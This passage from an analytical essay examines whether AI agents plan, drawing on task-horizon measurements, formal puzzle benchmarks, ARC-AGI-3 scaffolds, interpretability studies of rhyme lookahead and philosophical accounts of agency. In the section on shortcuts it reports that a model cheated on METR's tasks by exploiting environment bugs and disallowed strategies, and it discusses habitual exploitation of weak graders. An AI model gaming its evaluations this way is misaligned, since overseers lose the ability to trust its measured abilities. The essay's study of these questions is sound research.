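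For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The plan's presence therefore mattered much more for the next action than for later ones. But in a small exploratory test with the reasoning model Qwen3, the difference grew over the run, so the effect doesn't fade in all language models.

Fading doesn't mean that the agent had abandoned its plan. Both versions of the record included the agent's earlier actions and stated thoughts, which it had produced with the plan in view. After one step, these could give the model most of the information in the plan. A change in the hidden state also doesn't necessarily change the action.

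It is harder to tell from the evidence whether an agent's reasoning just before an action produces that action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports in an appendix that adding an instruction to disregard "mismatched" reasoning changed the model's action in only 5.8% of cases. The reasoning may have influenced the action too strongly for the instruction to override it, or it may never have determined the action at all. A more direct test would replace an agent's plan halfway through a run with a different but equally good one and check which plan its later actions follow.

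### Shortcuts that count as failures

A model's horizon can also depend heavily on how METR treats cheating, which it defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in its standard scaffold.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours. The interval for that estimate was much wider, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little or no data remained for several of the long tasks. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what Sol can do, and it warns that prompts and task wording may also affect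 how often a model cheats.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring whether agents can do the work, but less so when measuring how well they plan. To cheat, an agent may have to work out what determines its score, see that some unintended action would affect it, and take that action to get a passing result. That is means-end reasoning, possibly over several steps, but METR records it as a failure, as it does a run in which an agent repeats a broken command until its budget runs out.

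Some shortcuts show less thought. A model whose training often rewarded it for exploiting a weak grader may look for weaknesses out of habit. Only the record of a run could show whether the agent worked out the shortcut during that run, and even the record is uncertain evidence if the agent's stated reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how it chose.

The 270-hour figure would be no better as a measure of planning, because it includes hours of human work that the agent skipped by taking shortcuts.

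## Tests that separate planning from recall

Finding the mistakes in an agent's log takes judgment, but in a puzzle with formal rules, a computer can check every move and work out beforehand whether any plan would succeed. These puzzles are much smaller than a day of software work, but testers can change the names, the rules or the goal and measure how the success rate changes.

Success on a puzzle has three possible explanations. The system may recall the plan, or a similar one, from its training. It may have a general ability to plan that works about as well in unfamiliar settings as in familiar ones. Or it may have a limited ability to work out new plans, only in settings that resemble those it knows. A new problem in a familiar setting rules out only recall. Telling general ability from limited ability requires an unfamiliar setting.

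### How a formal model checks each move

Planning researchers describe such puzzles in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. For each action, PDDL lists the facts that must hold beforehand (its preconditions) and the facts that the action makes true or false. In Blocksworld, the field's standard puzzle, a hand rearranges blocks on a table by picking a block up from the table, putting it down, unstacking it from another block or stacking it on one. The hand holds one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on it (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026).

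Suppose the goal is a tower with block A on block B and B on block C. The checker starts from a list of facts: C is on A, A and B are on the table, nothing is on B or C, and the hand is empty. If a plan opens by picking up A, the checker rejects it at the first move because C is on A. If the plan opens by unstacking C, the move is legal, so the checker deletes "C is on A" and "the hand is empty" and adds that the hand holds C and that nothing is on A. It checks each remaining move the same way, then compares the final list with the goal.

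A checker can also detect short lookahead by counting moves. A solver that tries to put A on B first does so in four legal moves, but then has to take the tower apart to put B on C, and finishes in ten. A solver that looks further ahead puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, and finishes in six. Both plans are valid, but the four extra moves show that the first solver didn't foresee having to move A again.

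In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the system reads an ordinary English description of the puzzle, and only the checker has the formal model, written in PDDL. Searching every state that legal moves can reach gives the shortest plan or proves that none exists. A check of the final result alone would pass a plan that reached the goal through an illegal move, and it would not distinguish a plan with one bad step from one that never came near the goal.

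### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench, a collection of such puzzles, in 2023. They found that language models' plans often looked plausible but failed the check. One part, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but changes the names, so that picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object and unstacking becomes "feasting". The prompt still gives every rule in the new words. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), such a design tests whether models rely on common-sense knowledge and how much worse they do without it.

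The models of 2023 did badly, which was evidence against a general planning skill. A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), did much better. It was still unreliable on larger and renamed problems, and it recognised only 27% of impossible Blocksworld tasks as impossible.

Some newer models have nearly closed the gap. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests models on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and a renamed logistics puzzle. Google's Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% on average without outside help, and its success rate varied by only about one percentage point between sets. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% and Gemini-2.5-flash 74.7%, and both did far better on some sets than on others. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the researchers' system, which works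 through PDDL and solved every problem in three of the four sets. It is odd that a leading model did poorly where a small, fast one did well, and the difference may come more from settings, such as how long each model reasons, than from ability.

The uniform 97% score is consistent with a general skill. But PlanBench, including its renamed problems, has been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on both the puzzles and the strange vocabulary.

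*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) partly avoids this worry by using newly invented sets of names. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on both the plain and the renamed puzzles. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, did well on both, but its successful solutions to the renamed puzzles typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than its solutions to the plain ones. Smaller models that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model did poorly on the renamed puzzles.

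QwQ could not have recalled whole plans for the renamed puzzles, because nobody had written plans in those words before. Its longer responses to these puzzles suggest that familiar names save it a lot of work, so how general its planning skill seems can depend on how much it may write before answering. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it would have failed most of the renamed puzzles.

### Fifty tasks, ten of them impossible

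Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues set the same 4,096-token limit for each call when models wrote out whole plans in their October 2026 study. The limit probably mattered less there because they deliberately left out reasoning models. They wanted to test the prompting strategies and agent designs that developers had proposed for non-reasoning models and that people credit with giving language models the ability to plan.

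The study has ten tasks in each of five domains. Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics come from the planning literature. In Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms, and in Logistics, trucks and an aeroplane deliver packages. The researchers wrote the other two. LoadBalancing assigns traffic to servers with limited capacity, and Hospital assigns patients to beds, where a transfer leaves a dirty bed behind. The shortest plan for each task ranges from two to 63 moves. In the three older domains, random strings replace the objects' names, so a plane might be "air_4f77ec", but the actions keep meaningful names.

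Two tasks in each domain are impossible, usually because of a small change to a possible one. For example, one change removes the only truck from the destination city, and another requires a tower in which every block stands on another, so none can be at the bottom.

Each of four models tried every task offline under six prompting strategies, writing out a complete plan each time, for a total of 1,200 episodes. Each model also tried every task online under three agent designs, where it could inspect the puzzle and make one move at a time, for a total of 600 episodes. The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved when it answered directly, when it reasoned in writing first, and when it acted as a simple agent that alternates a thought with a tool call.

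| Model | Offline, direct answer | Offline, reasoning first | Online, simple agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o's 77.5% and 40% were the best results in the study. Written reasoning seems to help three of the four models, but no difference between strategies is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only 40 tasks, a strategy had to gain about 25 points to reach significance. The most elaborate strategy, which searches over several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and did worse for three of the models.

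Offline, between 46% and 64% of plans for possible tasks contained at least one illegal move, depending on the strategy, and those plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that were legal throughout usually reached the goal, and 83% of successful plans were as short as possible. The models mostly moved toward the goal but failed to track what each move had changed.

Online agents could check the state of the puzzle before each move at no risk, and the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. But they checked before only 7.3% of their moves, and they never checked in 58% of the episodes in which they made at least one move. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews each move, hardly changed the share of illegal moves. It mainly made episodes run out of time, because every rejected proposal used up a call.

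Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had proved that acting is never harder than planning in advance, given enough calls, so the drop from 77.5% to 40% is due to the agents. They attribute it to agents committing to one move before they have a complete plan. That fits the numbers, but they didn't test it, for example by making agents write the whole plan first.

Systems recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. Thirteen of the 22 correct offline detections came from a single Gripper task in which the robot can never pick up a ball. Systems wrongly judged a possible task impossible in only one of 1,440 episodes. Online, about nine in ten episodes in which agents failed to recognise an impossible task ended in an illegal move, so the agents were still trying when the episode stopped.

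Rote recall doesn't explain these results well. LoadBalancing and Hospital were both newly written, yet across all models and strategies LoadBalancing was the easiest domain offline and Hospital the hardest. Plan length also explains little, since models did slightly better on Logistics, where plans run to 63 moves, than on Hospital, where they run to no more than 11. But the models overlook preconditions too often to have a dependable general skill. Because the action names kept their everyday meanings, the study can't show how much the models' limited skill depends on familiar content.

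It also gives little evidence about the strongest agents of 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from the summer of 2024, and the Gemini 2.0 models from around the start of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on a widely used index of model ability that same month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Both are more than two years newer than GPT-4o, and models of this generation can reason at length before they act. The PlanBench results suggest that they would do much better on the possible tasks, but how they would do on the impossible ones is harder to guess.

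The study also ends an episode after one illegal move, so an agent cannot recover from errors as it can in most of METR's tasks. This difference strongly affects how long a plan an agent can complete. An agent that makes a legal move 95% of the time would get through a 20-move plan 36% of the time under this rule. If it could retry each illegal move once, with the same chance of success, it would get through 95% of the time.

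Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose the strict rule because an illegal move in a hospital or a data centre can do real damage. They concede that a milder rule would favour online agents and leave open whether the agents would then recover. So an agent that often errs and repairs its errors would score low here but have a long task horizon on METR's chart.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than PlanBench to testing planning on unfamiliar content. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of 135 small games on a coloured grid, 110 of them private. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and a click, and gets no instructions, so it has to work out from the screen what each key does and how to win.

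*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation tried to prevent recall. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers avoided resemblance to existing video games. They also tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too alike. Random play must not beat a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

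Each level is scored by comparing the system's number of moves with that of a typical successful human. If the human needs *h* moves and the system needs *a*, the score is (h/a)², up to a small bonus for beating the human. A system that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Trial and correction, which METR's tasks mostly don't penalize, does lower it, so a system does better if it works out where a move leads before making it.

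Humans "solve 100%" of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. The scoring penalizes extra moves heavily, so someone who needs 1.4 times as many moves as the baseline loses half the marks.

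Scores rose very fast, and they depend on the scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a harness).

| Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | OpenAI's, with earlier reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official (Standard) | 62.7% |
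| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the score, but the article doesn't name the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison most people saw in September, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used a different scaffold for each model.

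OpenAI's experiment explains much of the difference. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. Sol could see its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, almost tripled the score and cut the model's output to a sixth. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses standard settings so that comparisons between companies are fair. Both positions are reasonable, since scores under standard settings and scores under each company's best settings measure different things.

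Memory seems to have mattered more for planning than the amount of reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter, which keeps its earlier reasoning state, but 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard scaffold. An agent that can't keep its conclusions can't keep a subgoal either, however well it reasons at each step.

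Other scaffolds supply the strategy itself. Researchers wrote some of them after studying three of the public games, and ARC Prize then ran them on the rest. A Duke University scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The people who wrote it deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own scaffold. This vendor's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scaffold contributes.

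Astra's games are the best evidence in this section that a system chose moves for their results. For each game it wrote notes in its own shorthand, with the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and ordered lists of moves still to make. One entry lists extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. On 96% of levels Astra used fewer moves than the median person who finished them, and on average about half as many. A leading model that understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

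Recall of solutions can't explain this, because the games were private, but familiarity with similar games might explain part of it. The foundation believes that companies' models had practised heavily, by accident or on purpose, on puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code although nobody had mentioned it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra trained on thousands of small invented games. If it did, it may have learned habits that help in any grid game, such as pressing each key once and watching what moves. It would still have had to work out each new game's rules and plan within them, which takes more than following a routine, but the skill might not extend far beyond games of this sort.

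Most of the games also take a person only a few minutes. Their rules are fixed, every game has a definite end, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. According to a TecStudio article relaying a report by the technology site Wccftech, users complained that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, paused in long jobs to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops. It scored the same as its predecessor on one index of coding agents. Complaints in a model's first days are weak evidence, but they suggest that skill at unfamiliar puzzles lasting minutes doesn't automatically carry over to long jobs.

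### Lookahead inside the model

Astra wrote its plans down, but researchers have also looked for lookahead that a model never writes, inside its network. Rhyming verse is useful for this because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) separates two ways a model could end a line with a rhyme. It might improvise, choosing the rhyming word only when it gets there, or settle on a candidate before starting the line and write towards it.

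In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku considered possible rhyming words before writing a line of verse. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas. After the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed.

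The insertion matters because a feature for "rabbit" might be active at the line break merely through the model's association of the word with carrots, which the first line mentions. If changing the feature changes the whole line, the model is using the feature to write it.

Later studies on models with published weights have had mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break. It succeeded in all three families, and did better in larger models. But copying the internal state at the line break from one run into another had almost no effect on the ending, except in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the rhyming word at the end of the first line until they had to produce a rhyme.

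In most of these models, the information is present at the line break, but the model doesn't use it from that position. This can happen because a first line ending in "stayed" already narrows down the next rhyme, and a classifier can detect that whether or not the model has selected one.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the Qwen3 family in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using a method closer to Anthropic's. They found an interpretable circuit for rhyming in the larger models, but the second line begins "with little planning". About halfway through the line, features that mark its approaching end become active and influence the words that lead to the rhyme, so the lookahead covers a few words.

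*Planning or Improvisation?* describes a direct attempt to repeat Anthropic's intervention on open models, in which the researchers could not reproduce a plan at the line break. Changes there had no effect on the rhyme in any of their tests. Changes close to the rhyming word had a strong effect. Random changes also had their largest effect there, though it was much smaller. The researchers caution that their method finds features that write a rhyming word, so it would miss a plan stored in some other form.

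These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, and Gemma-3-27B behaves a little like it. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because the company hasn't published the model's weights. For now, it looks like only some large language models plan at the line break.

Where lookahead does occur, it isn't rote recall, since Haiku composed a new line for an ending the researchers had chosen. But it is doubtful that this is a general skill. Verse is common in training data, and a model can predict it better by preparing the ending of a line early, so preparing a rhyme may itself be a learned routine that includes looking ahead.

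Even if this finding were well established, it would show little about planning over hours, partly because the model controls the whole line of verse. Nothing happens between "his" and "rabbit" that could upset the plan, so the model doesn't have to predict how anything outside it will respond. An agent restructuring a database has to predict how other programs will react, and revise its plan when one of them breaks.

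While a model writes a rhyming line, the internal state it computed at the line break stays available for every later word. In a run of several hours, the scaffold may have summarised or deleted the text from which the model computed its plan, so a plan that existed only inside the network would probably be gone. The subgoals of a long task also depend on each other, whereas a rhyme is a single target a few words away.

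Conversely, a model that improvises its rhymes may still plan a day's work if it writes the plan down and goes back to it, as Astra did in its games. For a long task, the closest counterpart to Anthropic's experiment would be to find where a coding agent represents a step it will take an hour later, change that representation, and see whether the agent prepares for a different step.

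## Planning as a dimension of agency

Tests that rename a puzzle or invent a new game can show whether a system planned on one occasion. Some theorists of agency want a more general measure of how well a system can plan, and they treat planning as one dimension of agency among several, not as its defining feature. On their accounts, an AI agent that can complete longer tasks could score higher on planning even if it lacks much else that a planning person has. Whether it would score higher depends on what they mean by planning far ahead.

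### Planning by degrees

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system tends to have more agency if it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so, if its actions affect the world with no human in between, if it behaves as though it was built to achieve a particular objective, and if it was designed or trained for long-term planning. A search engine has little agency, because its user has to choose the papers and write the literature review, while a system that writes the review from just the topic has more. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics to explain why AI agents bring new risks.

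Chan and colleagues define long-term planning as making decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, being able to "make predictions over a long time horizon", or both. A climate model that forecasts the year 2100 only makes predictions. A robot that assembles chairs makes dependent decisions, since it can't attach the back before the seat is in place, but it may not predict anything beyond the current chair. The definition seems to require a long time horizon only for predictions.

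Dung adopts this definition for planning, one of his five dimensions of agency. The others are goal-directedness, autonomy (starting its own activity and learning about the world), efficacy (affecting the world without help), and intentionality (acting for reasons). He replaces "designed/trained" with "able", so that planning depends on what a system can do. On his reading, a system also scores higher the further ahead it can plan. He thinks this adds to agency because such a system can act on long-term goals and depends less on its immediate situation.

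Following Butlin, Dung also requires a planning system to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it can treat an outcome as good because it makes a desired result possible later, even if the outcome has no value in itself. The system must have learned this, because planning contributes to agency only if it is somewhat flexible. AlphaZero's planning would therefore count toward agency because it learned chess by playing against itself, while that of a chess program whose programmers wrote every rule for judging positions would not, however deeply it searched. Dung expects minimal planning in all mammals and many other animals, and expects higher degrees of planning to accompany general intelligence.

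Dung sets a very low minimum for planning and counts reinforcement learning systems such as Q-learners as minimal planners. A Q-learner, which stores a value for each action, can learn to set off toward a reward of 10 that lies twenty steps away. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the first action still has a value of about 1.2, although the system has no record of the steps in between. Dung places the difference between goal-directed and habitual control under goal-directedness rather than planning, so a system that only runs learned routines can still have a planning score above zero.

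The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) describes agents by a profile of seven capacities. The fifth, "planning and self-monitoring", is the capacity to formulate sequences of actions and carry them out over time in efficient pursuit of a goal. A climate model lacks this capacity because it doesn't carry out actions. A sponge larva lacks it too, though it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. Chai and Railton still see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent with a low profile. They write that today's AI agents form and evaluate sub-goals, while humans mostly set the end goals. Their definition of planning doesn't specify how far ahead a system must look.

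### Two meanings of "horizon"

Chan and colleagues use "long horizon" to mean how far into the future a system's predictions reach. Dung measures how far ahead a system can plan. METR's task horizon instead measures how long the work would take a skilled person. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose a chess engine takes a second to choose a move and looks ten moves ahead for each side. If the players take three minutes a move, the furthest positions it considers are an hour of play away. A person would need about three minutes to choose the same move, so it is a three-minute task by METR's method. Winning the whole game would take a person hours, so it is a much longer task, although the engine looks no further ahead.

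A coding agent has to move an old program to a new version of its programming language. All 240 of the program's tests now fail, and the test software stops at the first failure. The agent reads the error, changes a line, runs the tests again and reads the next error. At two minutes per repair, a person would need eight hours. Several people couldn't split the work, because each failure appears only after the previous repair. Yet the agent never needs to think beyond the next test result, which arrives a few seconds after each change.

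Dung's measure puts the chess engine far ahead of the coding agent, and METR's measure reverses the order. The coding agent satisfies half of Chan and colleagues' definition. Its decisions depend on one another, because each repair has to leave the earlier ones working. That half doesn't involve distance, so the eight hours are irrelevant to it. Neither system has more agency overall on Dung's account, which ranks one system above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The engine scores higher on planning, but the coding agent scores higher on another dimension because it affects files that people use, while the engine affects only a game.

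Someone who argues that an agent deserves a high planning score because it has a long task horizon is therefore using "horizon" in two senses. The argument would work if long tasks always needed long lookahead, but the job with the failing tests doesn't.

Dung suggests three ways to find out how well a system plans. Researchers can examine the system's algorithm. AlphaGo, for example, simulates future play, which is enough to show that it has some planning ability. Researchers can also look at how the system was trained, since reinforcement learning typically produces sensitivity to instrumental value. Or they can observe whether the system consistently achieves its goals over long periods at the expense of less important short-term ones.

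The last method could apply to METR's runs. An agent with the 240 failing tests might spend its first hour writing a program that converts the old code automatically, while the number of passing tests stays at zero. This behavior, which would appear in the record of the run but not in its score, would be good evidence that the agent considers more than the next result, especially if such a tool were unusual for that kind of job.

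Dung also observes that a chatbot that can't carry knowledge between conversations is severely limited in planning over longer periods. A scaffold that saves notes between sessions partly removes this limit. A planning score, like a task horizon, would then measure the model and its scaffold together.

### Steering back to a target

The best argument for linking task length to planning comes from a 2023 post by Nate Soares, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, and doesn't rely on lookahead. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, called the argument vague but thought its conclusion almost a tautology.

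Soares argues that long tasks involve getting a large, only partly visible world into a particular state, and that such a world will interfere with any plan. A system that switched targets after each obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a system that reliably finishes long tasks must keep returning to the same target. He calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense and makes no claim about what happens inside the system. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but it would make sense to say this of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

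In remarks that a commenter quoted under the post, Soares also argues that a complete plan made beforehand can't replace this steering. If a biologist expects to run ten experiments, each with five possible results, a plan for every case would have to interpret almost ten million sequences of results, while a biologist who responds to results as they arrive has to interpret only ten. For the same reason, no chess program can list all its moves before the game starts.

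By this argument, any system that completes long tasks in a surprising world is likely to maintain subgoals and recover from errors. It is less likely to look far ahead, because the more the world surprises an agent, the less it gains from working out distant consequences. So if Soares is right, a long task horizon is evidence of the kind of planning that keeps an aim through setbacks, which Dung's measure of distance largely misses.

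Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that agents built on language models already adjust to obstacles, and that this isn't the kind of wanting people disagree about. Such an agent proposes ways to get whatever result the user asks for. Christiano thinks the important question is whether it would keep pursuing one result after the user asked for another, which Soares's definition doesn't require. On Christiano's view, the target may stay fixed during a long task because the instructions stay in the context, and a different prompt would give the agent a different target.

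Another commenter described how an AI system could complete a long project with only short-term goals. A person would rate each hour of the system's work on a six-month project by how well it seems to serve the project. Training on those ratings might produce a system that aims only for the reviewer's approval of the current hour's work. The commenter compared this to a corporation, which can pursue a goal for years although many of its employees are mainly trying to satisfy a manager. Someone replied that corporations are full of people with desires, since employees want to please their bosses and the bosses want to please theirs. The commenter agreed, but doubted that any of these desires had to concern the distant future.

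Both sides can be right, because they draw the boundary of the agent in different places. The reviewer and the AI system together keep returning to the six-month goal, so together they want it in Soares's sense, while the AI system alone may have aims that last an hour. A task horizon also measures the model, the scaffold and the user's instructions together, so it can't show which of them keeps the work directed at the goal. A test could give an agent its goal only once, remove any tests or counters that restate it, and check whether the agent returns to the goal after a long interruption. The two agents that left their houses unlocked in the survival game may have failed something like this test.

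Soares also claims, with less argument, that the target a system pursues need not be the one it had in training or the one its users asked for. The cheating METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description.

### Forgiving and unforgiving environments

How strong a conclusion Soares's argument supports depends on how often the environment surprises the agent and whether the agent can undo its mistakes. With the 240 failing tests, surprises are frequent because the agent learns about each fault only when it appears, but bad repairs are easy to undo. The agent has to keep returning to the same target, as Soares says, but this is easy because the test software reports after every change how far away the target is. An agent could finish the job by doing little more than trying plausible changes until the next test passed. It would want working code only in a weak sense, because it would be stuck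 as soon as it met an obstacle that none of its usual changes could fix.

In an unforgiving environment, returning to the target isn't enough, because some mistakes leave no way back. Suppose an agent has to move a hospital's records to a new system in ten stages, and at each stage there is a 10% chance that something unexpected destroys data. An agent that simply responds to problems will finish all ten stages without a loss only 35% of the time. If it copies the data before each stage, it can restore what it loses and try again. The copy is useless unless something goes wrong later, so an agent that makes one because it foresees the danger is looking ahead. In effect it plans by making its environment more forgiving. (An agent may also copy data out of habit, since every manual recommends it.)

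The argument fails if an environment is predictable but allows no recovery from mistakes. A person crossing a minefield with an accurate map needs a correct route and the care to follow it, but can't step on a mine and then correct course. Formal puzzles that end at the first illegal move are similar. Success on them is evidence of planning, at least when the puzzle is new to the system, but it doesn't show that the system could return to its target after a setback.

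METR's tasks are mostly forgiving and include few outside surprises, so a long horizon on them is decent evidence that an agent with its scaffold keeps working toward a target through setbacks caused by its own ignorance and mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would do so through setbacks that other people cause or that nobody can reverse. Soares's argument concerns the real world, where both kinds of setback are common, so it would apply with more force to an agent that ran a business for a year than to one that passed METR's longest task.

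### Planning in arguments for free will and moral agency

Some philosophers argue that AI agents have free will because of what these agents can do. The argument usually starts from *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025), which sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have more than one course of action open to it, and its intentional states must control what it does. List decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour better than any other description.

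The philosopher Frank Martela applied this approach in 2025 to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft using a language model, and to an imaginary killer drone called Spitenik. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he concludes that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that understanding and predicting what the latest AI agents do requires assuming they have free will. His case starts with agents that combine a language model with planning units and break goals down into concrete plans, as described in the paper's abstract, which Hudson reprints in a Neuroscience News announcement.

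Planning supports the condition of intentional agency because it makes it more useful to describe a system by its goals. If Voyager gathers wood, makes a table and then makes a pickaxe, an observer who knows that its goal is iron can make sense of all three actions and guess the next one. But List's test depends on whether a system can be explained just as well without goals, not on how far ahead it plans. He denies that a simple chess computer has free will, even though it compares every legal move by an objective function, because it can be explained just as well as a machine that maps each position to the next. He thinks this would change if a system were so complex that such an explanation became impracticable. A coding agent might therefore be complex enough to pass even if it never looks beyond the next test result, while a simple chess program that looks twenty moves ahead fails.

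List counts anything from slow deliberation to a fast, instinctive response as considering alternatives, so an agent can meet his condition of having alternatives without lookahead. When critics point out that many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, he replies that the capacity to take initiative comes in degrees, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. His example is a drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody specified in advance. "Long-term" here refers to how long the objective stays in force, which is closer to Soares's steering than to Dung's planning ahead.

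Evidence about planning bears most directly on control. List counts a state as controlling an action if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would still have acted that way with the state in similar circumstances. The experiments that altered coding agents' written plans can be read as tests of this. Devstral-small worked in much the same way without any plan, but it skipped a step more often when the plan omitted that step. By List's standard, the plan controlled only some of its behaviour. A long task horizon does not show whether a plan controls what an agent does.

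Even if an agent has free will in List's sense, its planning score doesn't show whether it acts for reasons, which Dung treats as a separate dimension of agency. To score high on that dimension, a system needs beliefs that it can combine with different desires and revise in the light of evidence. It must also own its reasons, for example by reflecting on them and endorsing or rejecting them. Planning doesn't imply any of this, and acting for reasons doesn't imply an ability to plan. AlphaZero looks much further ahead in chess than most people can, but its method doesn't require it to reflect on its goal of winning. A person who can't form new memories may be unable to follow a plan made that morning, yet may still weigh reasons well for a few minutes at a time.

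Moral agency requires still more. Chan and colleagues say their account isn't about it, and Dung sets it aside as a special form of agency that involves acting on moral reasons. List holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral cognition, which he thinks other animals arguably lack even though they have free will. Martela agrees that free will isn't sufficient for moral responsibility, though he thinks it brings AI one step closer to it. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) argues for moral agency in language models based on their responsiveness to reasons and the alignment of their values, and gives planning no special role.

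Planning may still matter to responsibility, because people usually blame someone less for harm they couldn't have foreseen. If an agent deletes an old database table and a clinic loses its appointments the next day, the agent's responsibility depends partly on whether it could have worked out that the clinic's software read from that table. That depends on its lookahead and what it knew about the clinic, not on how long the clean-up would have taken a person.

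## Planning as commitment over time

The graded accounts measure planning mostly by how far ahead a system looks. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts instead from how a decision about the future affects the person who makes it. It treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which shape a person's later thinking as well as her actions. Computer scientists soon built this idea into designs for artificial agents.

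### What an intention does

*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons why people don't decide everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, so someone who settles a question early can act on the answer later, when there is no time to think. People also have to coordinate with each other and with themselves at other times.

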